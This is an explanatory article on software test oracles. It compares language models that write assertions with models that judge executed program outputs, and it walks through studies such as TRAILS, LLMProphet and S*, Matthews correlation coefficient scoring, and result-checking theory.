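# Judging program outputs with a language model, compared with having it write test oracles

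## What is a test oracle, and in what two ways can a language model supply one?

Software testers run a program on chosen inputs and check its outputs. A test oracle is anything that can distinguish a right output from a wrong one, such as a person, a line of code or a second program. Since about 2020, testers have also been able to use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

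Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, split a test into four parts: an input, the program, the program's output, and the oracle. Their running example is a function called `isLeapYear`. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not. If the function returns false for 1900, it is correct, but whoever checks that answer needs some way of knowing that 1900 was not a leap year. A programmer who remembered only the rule about 4 would write a function that returns true for 1900, and no one could spot the error from the output alone.

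The right answers are easy to find for leap years, but for most real programs they aren't readily available and take a lot of effort to work out. This is called the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden, and point out that research on generating test inputs is well ahead of research on checking the results. A tool can produce thousands of inputs overnight, but somebody then has to look at thousands of outputs. They also quote Elaine Weyuker on "non-testable programs", which are written "to determine the answer in the first place" because nobody has it yet.

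### Kinds of oracle before language models

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 into four groups.

Specified oracles (317 publications) come from a formal specification, which describes the program's behaviour in logical or mathematical notation. For example, the leap-year rule can be written in one line of logic, and a computer can check any output against it. Most projects have no formal specification, and those that exist may leave out important details or describe results so abstractly that they are hard to match with the program's actual output.

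Derived oracles (245) come from another artefact: an earlier version of the program, a second program that another team wrote independently, the documentation, or a relation that should hold between several runs. An old `isLeapYear` can serve as the oracle for a rewritten one, although any bug in the old version then counts as correct behaviour.

Implicit oracles (76) rely on the general knowledge that certain events, such as crashes, are nearly always faults. They need no information about what the program is for, so they work on almost any program. An implicit oracle would catch a version of `isLeapYear` that crashes on 1900, but it doesn't help determine whether the correct answer is true or false.

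The last 56 publications deal with the case where no automatic oracle exists and a human tester has to do the work. Barr and colleagues divide this work into writing oracles and evaluating test outcomes.

Barr and colleagues reserve "specified" for formal notation and put ordinary-language documents under derived oracles. But research on language models mostly uses "specification" more loosely, to cover a problem statement, a requirement or a docstring (a programmer's comment describing what a function does). Mughal and Bilal widen the "specified" category in the same way.

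### Writing the oracle or being the oracle

The two human jobs carry over to language models almost unchanged.

A model can write an oracle that a computer then applies without further help from the model. For example, it can read the docstring of `isLeapYear` and write `assert isLeapYear(1900) == False`. This line is an assertion, which is test code that fails if its condition does not hold. Here, `False` is the expected output. Developers can read the assertion before they trust it, and rerun it after every change to the program using almost no compute. If the model got the expected output wrong, the assertion stays wrong until somebody notices.

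Written oracles differ in how much of the expected behavior they specify. *Test Oracle Automation in the Era of LLMs* (Molina, Gorla and d'Amorim, 2025) illustrates this with a stack, a data structure that adds and removes items at one end. An assertion in one test checks that the stack is not empty after two additions. A contract requires that after every call of the function that adds an item, the last element is the one just added. Neither gives the complete expected state of the stack. For leap years, a partial check might require that any year the function reports as a leap year is divisible by 4. All leap years meet this requirement, but the faulty function that returns true for 1900 also passes the check.

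The second way is for the model to judge the program's output after the program runs. The model receives the specification, the input 1900 and the output false, and answers "correct" or "incorrect". A language model in this role is an output judge, and an input together with its output is an input-output pair. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) presents a system of this kind in which the judge never sees the code. Judging produces no reusable test, so the next output needs another call to the model, and a second call on the same pair may give a different answer.

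`isLeapYear` is a slightly misleading example because it has only two possible outputs, so judging whether "false" is right takes the same knowledge as predicting it. The two tasks can differ in difficulty only for programs with more possible outputs, such as those that return a long list or a schedule.

So far researchers have mostly had models write oracles. Mughal and Bilal systematically reviewed 83 studies, 54 selected from the 2,436 records their database search returned and 29 found by following citations from those 54. In 65 of the 83 studies, the model produces an artefact that some other mechanism checks. In 16 the model itself is the judge, and in the remaining two it validates an oracle from another source.

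Of the 83 studies, 67 appeared in 2025 or 2026. At the start of 2025, Molina and colleagues found 37 studies that used language models to produce oracles, 29 of them for unit-test assertions, which check one small piece of a program. They listed the model as judge among the directions for future research. Comparing the two reviews gives only weak evidence of a trend towards judging, because they searched differently and Molina and colleagues were looking for oracle generation. Mughal and Bilal also excluded anything without peer review, so they probably left out a good deal in a field this young.

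(The same review contains another figure, 22, for "LLM-as-judge". That is the number of studies in which a model's judgement appears anywhere among the ways of reaching a verdict, and a study can use several. The figure of 16 counts studies by the model's main role.)

### Where the authority comes from

Mughal and Bilal mainly argue that researchers conflate questions they should ask separately. One question, which they call the mechanism, is how the verdict is computed, for example by running an assertion or asking a model. Another is where the verdict's authority comes from, meaning what one would cite if someone challenged it.

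In the assertion about 1900, the model might have taken the expected output from the docstring, from what it learned about calendars in training, or from the function's current behaviour. If the function is correct, all three sources give the same line of code. If the function wrongly returns true, copying its behaviour gives `assert isLeapYear(1900) == True`, a test that passes now and will fail once somebody fixes the bug. An oracle based on the code's current behaviour can therefore detect later changes but not a fault that is already there.

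The main source of authority is a specification in 35 of the 83 studies, the code or its existing tests in 17, the model's own knowledge in 17, criteria that a person supplies in 7, a separate implementation in 5 and an earlier version in 2. No study relies mainly on crashes and similar signals. The verdict needs no specification in 42 studies, just over half. Mughal and Bilal concede that a few missed studies could bring this share just below half, though it would still be large.

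The sources that judges rely on are just as mixed. Of the 22 studies in which a model's judgement helps to decide the verdict, nine rest mainly on the model's own knowledge, eight on a specification, three on human criteria, one on an earlier version and one on the code. Several of those without a specification concern mobile apps, where the model judges from the screen whether the app is behaving as such apps normally do. That is a different task from checking an output against a problem statement, so results for one may not carry over to the other.

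A fair comparison between judging outputs and writing oracles gives both the same authority, such as the same docstring, so that only the mechanism differs. If the judge sees the docstring while the written assertion is derived from the code, the judge may win only because it had the docstring.

Mughal and Bilal go further and argue that the source of authority limits how far anyone should trust a verdict. They acknowledge that this claim is conceptual, and they did not measure error rates by source. A specification can be defective, and a model can misread a good one when writing an assertion or judging an output. Sorting studies by source also takes interpretation. The two rounds of coding agreed on the main source for 40 of the 48 studies found through the database search and 25 of the 29 found through citations.

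### False alarms, missed bugs and the Matthews correlation coefficient

An oracle can make two kinds of error. It raises a false alarm when it rejects a correct program or output. For example, `isLeapYear(1900)` correctly returns false, but a judge that doesn't apply the exception for century years marks this as an error. An oracle misses a bug when it accepts an incorrect program or output. Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if it accepts only correct behaviour, and so misses no bugs, and *complete* if it accepts all correct behaviour, and so raises no false alarms. They add that oracles cannot in general be both.

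Molina and colleagues consider false alarms the more serious fault, because each one sends a developer looking for a bug that does not exist, whereas an oracle that misses bugs can still be strengthened. In practice, which fault is worse depends on who acts on the verdict. If nobody checks a program again after the oracle accepts it, a missed bug is more serious.

Of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, 38 report weak or missing assertions, which let bugs through, and 11 report assertions so strict that they reject correct behaviour. These figures count the studies that mention each problem, so the problems' actual frequency may be quite different. To test their oracles, 52 studies compared them with oracles already accepted as right, and only 13 planted faults in programs to see whether the oracles caught them.

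Researchers reduce both kinds of mistake to one score. In a made-up example, a judge looks at 100 outputs, of which 80 are correct and 20 are incorrect.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output is correct | 72 | 8 (false alarms) |
| Output is incorrect | 8 (missed bugs) | 12 |

The judge is right 84 times out of 100. That sounds respectable until one notices that a "judge" which accepts everything, without reading it, would be right 80 times. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this by using all four counts. Write *a* for correct outputs accepted, *b* for false alarms, *c* for missed bugs and *d* for incorrect outputs rejected. Then

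$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The top of the fraction is 72 × 12 − 8 × 8 = 800. The brackets underneath are the table's row and column totals (80, 20, 80 and 20). Their product is 2,560,000, whose square root is 1,600, so the MCC is 800 / 1,600 = 0.5.

A perfect judge scores 1, one that is always wrong scores −1, and one that tosses a coin scores 0 on average. The formula gives 0/0 for a judge that accepts everything. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) replace the zero counts with a tiny number, let it shrink, and find that the score tends to 0, as one would want.

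They also note that swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" doesn't change the MCC, which helps here because usage varies. Molina and colleagues call a false alarm a false positive, but it is a false negative in a table where "positive" means "correct output".

The gap between accuracy and MCC can be large. Chicco and Jurman (2022), in *An Invitation to Greater Use of Matthews Correlation Coefficient in Robotics*, give a case with 91 positive and 9 negative items where accuracy is 0.9 and the MCC is about −0.03. (They describe the classifier as labelling everything positive. Their figures actually fit one that labels 99 items positive and gets its single "negative" wrong, but the point survives.)

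The MCC also depends on the share of incorrect outputs. Suppose the judge in the table still accepts 90% of correct outputs and rejects 60% of incorrect ones, but now sees 1,000 outputs of which only 50 are incorrect. Its accuracy rises to 88.5% and its MCC falls to about 0.33. Scores from two collections of programs with different shares of faulty ones are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same judge. Experiments also differ in whether the four counts are of verdicts on single outputs or on whole programs. This matters because a program can return correct outputs on nearly every input and still be wrong.

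## How does a model judge an executed input-output pair against a specification?

An output judge gives a verdict on one run of a program. Judging the program itself also requires picking inputs worth trying, running the program on them and combining the judge's verdicts. Tambon and Papadakis's system, TRAILS (Targeted Reasoning Agreement via Inputs and Specifications), automates all of these steps. It starts from a specification in ordinary language and a single program that may or may not be correct. It assumes only that the specification is right, and it has no tests, worked examples, second program to compare with or user to ask.

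### Choosing the inputs and running them

A model first reads the specification and lists the scenarios it implies. Testers call this category partitioning. They divide the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then try some inputs from each group. For `isLeapYear`, the groups are years not divisible by 4, such as 2023; years divisible by 4 but not by 100, such as 2024; years divisible by 100 but not by 400, such as 1900; and years divisible by 400, such as 2000. Tambon and Papadakis include this step because models asked directly for inputs tend to produce common cases and miss the edge cases where the bug may be.

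The model describes each scenario in free text, including any preconditions, such as a number having to be positive. Logical formulas would be more exact, but free text is better for awkward cases, such as an error that the program should raise under certain conditions.

TRAILS uses a separate prompt to determine what the program needs to run. Some programs take arguments, others read from standard input, and others need temporary files. If a function sends a request to a website, the tester has to control the website's reply to reach all of the function's behaviours, so TRAILS has to identify when to replace the real website with a fake one.

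The model then writes concrete inputs for each scenario, and TRAILS runs the program on them. If the program crashes, TRAILS assumes that the input is invalid and the program is fine, so it shows a model the input and the error message and asks for a corrected input. In the experiments, each scenario was limited to three attempts, counting both generation and repair. After the last attempt fails, TRAILS skips the scenario. If several scenarios in a row produce no working input, it stops and labels the program incorrect without consulting the judge.

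This is a strange way to treat crashes, since they are the one signal that implicit oracles rely on. TRAILS does it because a crash can come from a faulty program or a bad input, and it can't easily distinguish the two. As a result, an input that exposes a real crash may never reach the judge.

Next, TRAILS records which lines of code each input executes. It drops inputs that execute the same lines as another input in the same scenario, and keeps at most three inputs per scenario. The experiments used three scenarios, so the judge receives at most nine input-output pairs per program.

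These limits can hide a bug in the leap-year function. Suppose the faulty version is a single line, `return year % 4 == 0`. Every input executes that line, so only one input per scenario is kept, and the judge gets at most three pairs for four natural groups of years. If the model leaves out the century years, every pair will be correct and the bug will go unnoticed, however good the judge is. Tambon and Papadakis acknowledge a related risk, that the line-coverage step may remove inputs that reach the same lines by different logical routes.

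### From verdicts on outputs to a verdict on the program

TRAILS runs the program on the surviving inputs and converts the outputs into a form that can go into a prompt. It then gives a model the specification and one input-output pair at a time. TRAILS prompts the model to reason step by step, explain itself, and answer CORRECT or INCORRECT. The model doesn't see the code, and there is no expected output.

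Tambon and Papadakis used three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, each small enough to fit on one consumer graphics card: Qwen3Coder, Devstral-Small and Olmo3.1-Instruct. They chose models without built-in reasoning, or switched it off, so any reasoning comes from the prompt. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0.5, so the answers vary somewhat from run to run.

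The program's score is the share of its pairs that the judge marks CORRECT. If the judge looks at *n* pairs and marks *k* of them CORRECT, then TRAILS accepts the program when

$$\frac{k}{n}\ge\tau$$

where τ is a threshold. This is a decision rule, a way of combining several verdicts on outputs into one verdict on the program. (Tambon and Papadakis don't spell out what happens when the score equals the threshold exactly. The formula assumes that the program then passes.) They report results for thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and settle on 0.8. Since *n* is small, the threshold comes down to how many rejections a program can survive:

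| Pairs judged | Rejections allowed at 0.6 | At 0.7 | At 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the judge sees the faulty leap-year function's outputs for 2024, 1900 and 2000 and rejects only the one for 1900, the function scores 2/3, or about 0.67, and fails at a threshold of 0.8.

One wrong output is enough to prove a program wrong, but some rejections are allowed because the judge makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs, and that these errors are independent. A correct program with nine pairs would then have no rejections only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). If one rejection is allowed, it passes 77% of the time. But the same allowance lets through a program that is wrong on exactly one of the nine inputs, even if the judge rejects the wrong output, because 8/9 is above the 0.8 threshold.

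The assumption that the judge's errors are independent is also optimistic. A judge that misreads a sentence of the specification will probably make the same mistake on every pair the sentence applies to, so allowing one rejection doesn't help much.

The threshold of 0.8 comes from the same two collections of programs on which Tambon and Papadakis report their results. One is LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, with programs written by an older model. The other is CoCoClaNeL, a set of problems and human-written solutions from contests on the website Codeforces. Tambon and Papadakis acknowledge that 0.8 may not suit other kinds of program and suggest tuning the threshold on a calibration set if one is available.

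TRAILS used about 19,000 to 22,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task on LiveCodeBench and 27,000 to 38,000 on CoCoClaNeL, compared with 1,100 to 2,500 for showing a model the code and asking whether it is correct. The verdicts use the most tokens on average, but their token use grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Most of the extra tokens go to repairs, which can take up half the total when the program has a crashing bug, because TRAILS then tries to repair valid inputs. On CoCoClaNeL, inputs needed many repairs even when the program was correct, because the models repeatedly got the standard input format wrong.

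### The coin game

Tambon and Papadakis illustrate the method with a problem from CoCoClaNeL. The program must determine whether Alice or Bob wins a coin game in which Alice moves first. For the input a = 2, b = 1, Alice should win, but the program under test answers "Bob".

A model was first given the specification and the code and asked whether the code was correct. It tried this input as an example, but nobody had run the program, so the model had no actual output to compare with the rules. It followed the code's logic to "Bob", took that to be the right answer, and judged the program correct.

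Under TRAILS, the judge instead received the specification, the input and the program's actual output. It had no code to follow, so it had to work out from the rules who should win. It rejected the output, "Bob", because it found that this contradicted the rules.

The second prompt in the example leaves out the code and adds a real output. Either change could explain the better verdict, and one example isn't enough to separate their effects.

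As with `isLeapYear`, only two results are possible, so a judge that knows "Bob" is wrong could have written "Alice" as the expected output. The example is a reasonable illustration of why one might hide the code, but it is very little evidence about whether judging an output is easier than predicting it.

### Why verify an output and not generate the oracle?

Tambon and Papadakis considered having the model reason its way to the expected output, which they call "doable" and possibly more informative. Their main objection is that several earlier studies found that models struggle to generate proper oracles, especially when the output has a complex type, such as a nested structure. They write that checking a concrete input-output pair "simplifies the process for the LLM", and it also gives the model a fixed reference for its reasoning.

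TRAILS was compared with two methods that read the code and return one verdict on the whole program. Neither has a model state expected outputs. TRAILS mostly scores higher, which is evidence for judging executed outputs over reading code, but it doesn't show how judging outputs compares with having a model write test oracles.

Their other reasons have the same limitation. One is that the code may be wrong, and seeing it may bias the model towards accepting its behaviour, a tendency that earlier studies of model-written tests had reported. That is a good reason to withhold the code, but one can withhold it just as easily from a model that writes assertions. Another is that combining verdicts on several inputs averages out some of the randomness in a single yes-or-no answer. Having a model write expected outputs for the same nine inputs would provide the same benefit.

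TRAILS is also designed to work with only one program. Some alternatives generate many programs for the same specification and look for agreement among them, which takes a lot of computation for larger pieces of code and assumes that incorrect programs will usually be wrong in different ways. Needing only one program is a practical advantage of TRAILS, but an assertion written from the specification would share it.

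The only remaining reason to favour judging over writing is that judging is a simpler task for the model. That is plausible, but it is an empirical question.

### Judging recorded assertions without a specification

In TRAILS, the judge has a specification to check against. In *From Implemented to Expected Behaviors* (2025), Ruberto, Perera and colleagues proposed a variant called LLMProphet, in which the judge has almost no specification.

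The approach starts from test generators, which are much older than language models. EvoSuite and Randoop, two well-known examples for Java, generate inputs, run the program and record its output as assertions. An oracle copied from the code's current behaviour passes by construction, so it can't reveal a bug that is already there.

A recorded assertion is an input-output pair written as a test. LLMProphet prompts a model with one assertion at a time to judge whether that assertion would also hold for a correct implementation. If the answer is no, the current program probably has a bug.

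The prompt contains the method signatures (class and method names, plus parameter names and types) but not the method bodies. It also contains the other recorded tests, all labelled as passing, as examples of how the program behaves. Because these examples come from the same possibly faulty program, the prompt includes a warning that some may be wrong and an instruction to leave those out of the reasoning. The model must then reason step by step and answer true or false.

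Ruberto and colleagues work through an example from a flight-booking program, whose method `findBestFlight` takes a preferred date and the number of days the customer is willing to move it. In the test, the preferred date is 20 May 2022 and the flexibility is four days. The program returned 15 May, and the tool recorded that date as the expected result.

Any date from 16 to 24 May would have been within the customer's range. Which of these nine dates is best depends on the program's internal logic, perhaps on prices or free seats, which the signatures don't include. So nobody could work out the expected output from the prompt. But a model can see that 15 May is wrong without knowing the right answer, because it is outside the range.

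This example illustrates judging much better than the coin game, because here judging does need less knowledge than predicting. However, it compares judging only with stating the exact expected date. A model could also write an assertion that the returned date lies within the range, which would catch the bug too and would be reusable.

Acceptance is much weaker evidence than rejection. If the program had returned 19 May, the judge should have accepted it, even though there might have been a better flight on the 21st. The judge is prompted to decide whether the assertion is "plausible", and a program that always returned the preferred date, whether or not there was a flight that day, would look plausible every time.

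The two methods also judge outputs on different grounds. TRAILS can cite a sentence of the specification when it rejects an output, while LLMProphet relies on what the model infers from a name like `flexibilityDays` and on its knowledge of flight booking. Ruberto and colleagues suggest that adding documentation comments would help, which would bring LLMProphet closer to TRAILS. They expect LLMProphet to do worse on unusual functions and on code with uninformative names.

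All five models they tried (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1, o1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B) rejected the 15 May assertion, even though one of the five examples in the prompt was itself wrong. They then asked GPT-4o the same flight-date question with two different asserted dates, 15 May (wrong) and 19 May (acceptable), varying the number of examples from zero to ten and how many of them were faulty. The test was very small, with 20 queries about one method of one class. GPT-4o answered 19 correctly. Its one error was rejecting 19 May when the prompt contained five examples, all faulty. It answered correctly when given ten examples, all faulty.

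This result supports few conclusions. The model was also right with no examples, so the experiment gives no sign that putting recorded tests in the prompt, the distinctive part of the design, helps. Ruberto and colleagues say that the examples had little effect in such a simple case and might matter more for complicated classes. They present the work as a new idea that still needs a prototype and a proper evaluation.

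### Choosing between programs by their outputs

A judge can also compare outputs from two programs and say which program is better. *S\** (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) has a model write many candidate programs for the same problem, then uses these comparisons to try to pick a correct one.

S\* first has the model write 16 programs. It runs each one on the problem's public tests, which are the few examples given with the problem statement, and lets the model revise the program based on the results for up to two rounds. Passing the public tests is only weak evidence that a program is correct. In CodeContests, one of the two collections of problems Li and colleagues used, a problem has on average 2 public tests and 202 hidden ones, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all the hidden ones.

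To select a program, S\* has a model write test inputs, runs all the programs on them, and groups those that return the same outputs. It then takes the groups two at a time and picks one program from each. A model looks for new inputs on which these two programs should behave differently, S\* runs both programs on them, and the model chooses the better program based on the results. The winner's group gets a point. Finally, S\* returns a random program from the group with the most points.

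Suppose that one candidate for `isLeapYear` checks only divisibility by 4 and another applies the full rule. They agree on 2023, 2024 and 2000, so judging their outputs for those years doesn't help choose between them. A model that compares the two programs can see that they will disagree on 1900, and the judge then needs to evaluate only that case. TRAILS, which derives its scenarios from the specification alone, might never try 1900. Candidate code can therefore help a model find inputs, even though it could mislead a judge. A system can in principle show the code to the model when it chooses inputs and hide it when it judges outputs.

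It isn't clear whether S\* gives the judge the code along with the outputs, because Li and colleagues print the prompts for writing, debugging and testing programs but not the one for choosing between two programs.

| | TRAILS | LLMProphet | S\* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the judge decides | Whether one output fits the specification | Whether a recorded assertion would hold for a correct class | Which of two programs behaved better |
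| What it sees | Specification, input, output | Signatures, the assertion, other recorded tests | Results of both programs on inputs meant to separate them |
| What it doesn't see | The code | The code inside the methods | The hidden tests (Li and colleagues don't say whether it sees the code) |
| Where the expected behaviour comes from | Specification | Names and the model's own knowledge | Problem statement |

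The S\* judge also has a different task, because it chooses between two programs whose outputs disagree. If only one output is right, at least one of the programs is wrong, and the judge may only need to identify which one breaks a rule. But S\* gives one program a point even when both are wrong. If the problem has several valid outputs, both programs can be right. The program that wins these comparisons is the best of the candidates, but it may still be wrong.

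Li and colleagues compared their selection method with three others on LiveCodeBench, with eight candidate programs per problem. One method picks at random among the programs that pass the public tests. Another has GPT-4o mini write further tests, including the expected outputs, and picks the program that passes the most. The third has a model compare the candidates' code without running it. The figures are the percentage of problems solved, with a column for each model that wrote the programs:

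| Selection method | Qwen-Coder-7B | Qwen-Coder-32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public tests only | 42.3 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 64.3 |
| Model-written tests | 42.3 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Judge reading code | 42.3 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 68.6 |
| S\* selection | 44.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 69.7 |

S\* beats both alternatives in every column, model-written tests by 0.5 to 3.8 points and the judge that reads code by 1.0 to 2.8. The margins are small, and Li and colleagues ran each experiment only once, on the version of LiveCodeBench they had also used to choose their settings.

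They conclude that model-written tests bring no improvement over the public tests alone, and they blame wrong expected outputs on poorly chosen inputs. The conclusion about improvement appears to rest on an arithmetic error. They report an average of 53.1 for model-written tests, below the 53.8 for public tests only. But the four scores for model-written tests average 55.3, and three of the four models did better with them. Either the average or one of the scores must be a misprint. If the scores are right, model-written tests recover 1.5 of the 3.6 points that S\* gains over public tests alone.

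Part of the remaining gap comes from S\*'s better inputs. It searches for inputs that distinguish two particular programs, while the written tests are the same for all candidates. To isolate the effect of judging, both methods would have to run on the same inputs, with the model stating the expected output in one case and choosing between the actual outputs in the other.

The headline results of S\* are much larger, but they include the benefit of writing 16 programs and debugging them. On 511 LiveCodeBench problems, for example, GPT-4o mini went from 40.9% with a single attempt to 61.3% with S\*. The results on CodeContests are more informative about selection, because Li and colleagues also report how many problems a perfect selector would have solved with the same candidates:

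| Model | Single attempt | S\* | Perfect selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Coder-7B | 1.8 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Qwen-Coder-14B | 9.7 | 21.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen-Coder-32B | 10.1 | 21.8 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.1 | 23.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-mini | 32.7 | 48.5 | 58.2 |

When at least one candidate was correct, S\* still returned an incorrect program for 10% (Qwen-Coder-7B) to 27% (Qwen-Coder-32B) of problems. The public tests had already helped remove bad candidates, so they must account for some of the successes, and the judge contributed less than it appears from the table. All of these models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

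A system can also choose between candidate programs without a judge. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiffCodeGen, which produces test inputs by fuzzing, meaning that it automatically generates many inputs and tracks which parts of the code they reach. It then selects a program based on how the candidates behave on those inputs, with no further calls to a model. The paper reports that DiffCodeGen does as well as or better than leading methods of this type while using a fraction of the time and tokens. But it needs several candidates to compare, so a developer with one program and a specification still needs an oracle from another source.

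## Why might judging an output be easier than predicting it?

Tambon and Papadakis had their models judge outputs partly because they expected this to be simpler than working out the right output. Four arguments are relevant to that expectation. They apply to different kinds of program, and one is mainly a reason to be careful when comparing scores.

A small task helps distinguish judging an output from predicting it. A program receives the list 3, 8, 5, 12, 7, 1 and the target 15, and must return two numbers from the list that add up to the target. Either 3 and 12 or 8 and 7 is a correct answer.

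### Anyone who can predict the output can also judge it

Suppose an input has exactly one correct output and a model can work it out. The model can then judge the program's output by comparing it with the correct one. So judging need never be harder than predicting, at least in principle.

An output that is easy to judge can still be hard to predict. Someone who sees at once that 8 + 7 = 15 may need a while to find two numbers that add up to 15 in a list of a thousand. One can turn a judge into a predictor by showing it each possible output until it accepts one, but this is practical only if there are few possibilities, as with `isLeapYear`. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, too many to show a judge one by one.

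The argument also implies which mistakes a judge would make if it works by predicting the output and comparing it with the program's. If its predictions are right 70% of the time, it will raise a false alarm on 30% of correct outputs. When the program's output is wrong, the judge will miss the bug only if it predicted the same wrong output. That should be rare when there are many possible outputs, unless the model and the programmer misread the specification in the same way. So a judge that predicts only moderately well would catch most bugs but raise many false alarms. An assertion with a model-written expected output has the same error pattern, because running it makes the same comparison.

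This argument shows that a good way of judging exists in principle, but a model may not use it. A model that only has to give a verdict may never work out the answer, especially if it doesn't reason first. If it does work out an answer, seeing the program's output may sway the calculation.

### A verdict is only one bit

An accuracy of 80% at judging and 50% at predicting doesn't show that judging is easier, because a random guess is more likely to be right when judging. A judge that guesses at random is right about half the time. A model that picks a random pair from the list of six numbers is right 2 times in 15, and if the program returns a long text, a random guess is almost never right.

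*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the accuracy a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict. To score above zero, a judge needs more than 90% accuracy when 10% of the candidate answers are wrong, and more than 50% when half are wrong.

One of their tests used the final scores of NBA games. For games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score to judge, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. The average of these rates is 84%, which is 34 points above the 50% expected from random guessing.

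But a coin flip is a weak baseline, because the model could also judge by predicting the score and comparing. With 50% accuracy at predicting, it would accept half of the right scores and reject nearly all of the wrong ones, for an average of about 75%. GPT 5.4 beats that by only 9 points, compared with 34 for the coin flip, so most of the apparent advantage of judging in this example comes from the scoring. The 9-point lead is also uncertain, because each of the three measured rates has a margin of error of 5 to 7 points.

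A cleaner comparison treats the written oracle as a judge too, and counts false alarms and missed bugs for both.

### Checking can take much less work than finding

Checking the answer "8 and 7" means adding the numbers and looking for them in the list. Finding it may mean trying up to 15 pairs, or 499,500 if the list has 1,000 numbers. A clever program needs only one pass through the list, so the difference is smaller for a computer than it is for someone trying every pair. The check still needs some care. If the target were 14, a faulty program might return 7 and 7, which has the right sum but uses 7 twice when the list contains it only once.

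Judging loses this advantage if the program has to say how many pairs add up to 15. The correct output is 2, which doesn't give the judge any numbers to add up or look for in the list, so it has to count the pairs itself. Some wrong answers are still easier to reject than others. The judge can reject an output of 1 once it finds two pairs, but it has to search the whole list to reject an output of 3.

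Computer scientists have studied this difference since the 1980s as "result checking". The usual reference is *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995). It defines a checker as an efficient program that accepts or rejects one result at a time, without trying to prove that the program being checked is right on every input. The checker may make random choices. Computing a result again with another program also checks it, but saves no work. *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* (Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues, 2007) recounts that researchers therefore looked for checkers more efficient than the best program known for the task.

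One specification can require both an easy check and a hard one. A sorting program's output, for example, must be in order and contain the same numbers as the input. Checking the order takes one pass through the output, but checking that the numbers match is essentially as difficult as sorting, according to *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*. A program that returns 3, 5, 5 for the input 3, 8, 5 passes the first check but fails the second. If the program also reports which position each number came from, a checker can do both checks in time proportional to the length of the list.

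Such a report is a certificate. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) argues that programs for complex tasks should always return one with the output. Its introductory example is a program that decides whether a graph, a set of points joined by lines, is bipartite, meaning that one can colour the points red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and according to the paper, the user learns nothing about the graph from that answer alone. A certifying program that answers yes also returns the colouring. If it answers no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines, around which the colours cannot alternate. Users can check either certificate without knowing why one of the two always exists.

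McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms and report that the checkers are usually much simpler than the programs they check. But for many problems nobody has found a suitable certificate, and the researchers call thinking of one "an art form that is still developing".

Optimisation tasks are a common hard case. Suppose the program must return the pair with the largest sum that doesn't exceed 14, and it returns 5 and 7. Adding them gives 12, which confirms that the pair is allowed but not that it is the best. The judge has to find a better pair, such as 8 and 5, to reject this answer. If the program had returned 8 and 5, which make 13, the judge would have to rule out every pair that makes 14 before accepting it. In the flight-date example, too, confirming that a date is allowed doesn't show that it is the best one.

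A certificate can help here too. Mehlhorn's slides, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, point to duality, in which the solutions of two related problems certify each other. For example, a program has to fill as many jobs as possible, giving each worker at most one job, and it fills two. If it also names two workers and no one else is qualified for any of the jobs, then no assignment can fill more than two, so the answer is optimal.

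The two possible answers don't always both have short certificates. If a logical formula can be made true, the values that make it true are easy to check. If it can't, the certificate is a proof. Each step is easy to check, but there may be very many.

Most programs that people want to test return no certificate, so an output judge has only the input and the output. The argument from work then applies to outputs like the pair, which contain the evidence needed to check them, but not to a count, a yes-or-no answer, the winner of the coin game or a claim that something is optimal.

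Even for the pair, the argument supports checking over predicting, but not an output judge over every written oracle, because a model can write the addition and the lookup as a few lines of code. The theory also measures difficulty in steps of computation, which are at best a rough guide to how hard a task is for a language model. A model may make a mistake in a simple check or recall a difficult answer from its training.

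### Several outputs may be valid

Suppose a program must return two numbers that add up to 15. A test that expects 8 and 7 raises a false alarm if the program returns 3 and 12, and a strict comparison also rejects 7 and 8 because the order differs. An output judge can accept all of these answers.

The test writer could instead list every valid answer, but language models seem to be bad at this. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one condition the model listed all the words that satisfy the rule, and in the other it judged the words one at a time. The results are F1 scores (maximum 1), which combine the share of accepted words that satisfy the rule with the share of words satisfying the rule that the model accepted.

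| Model | Listing all valid words | Judging each word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.98 | 0.98 |
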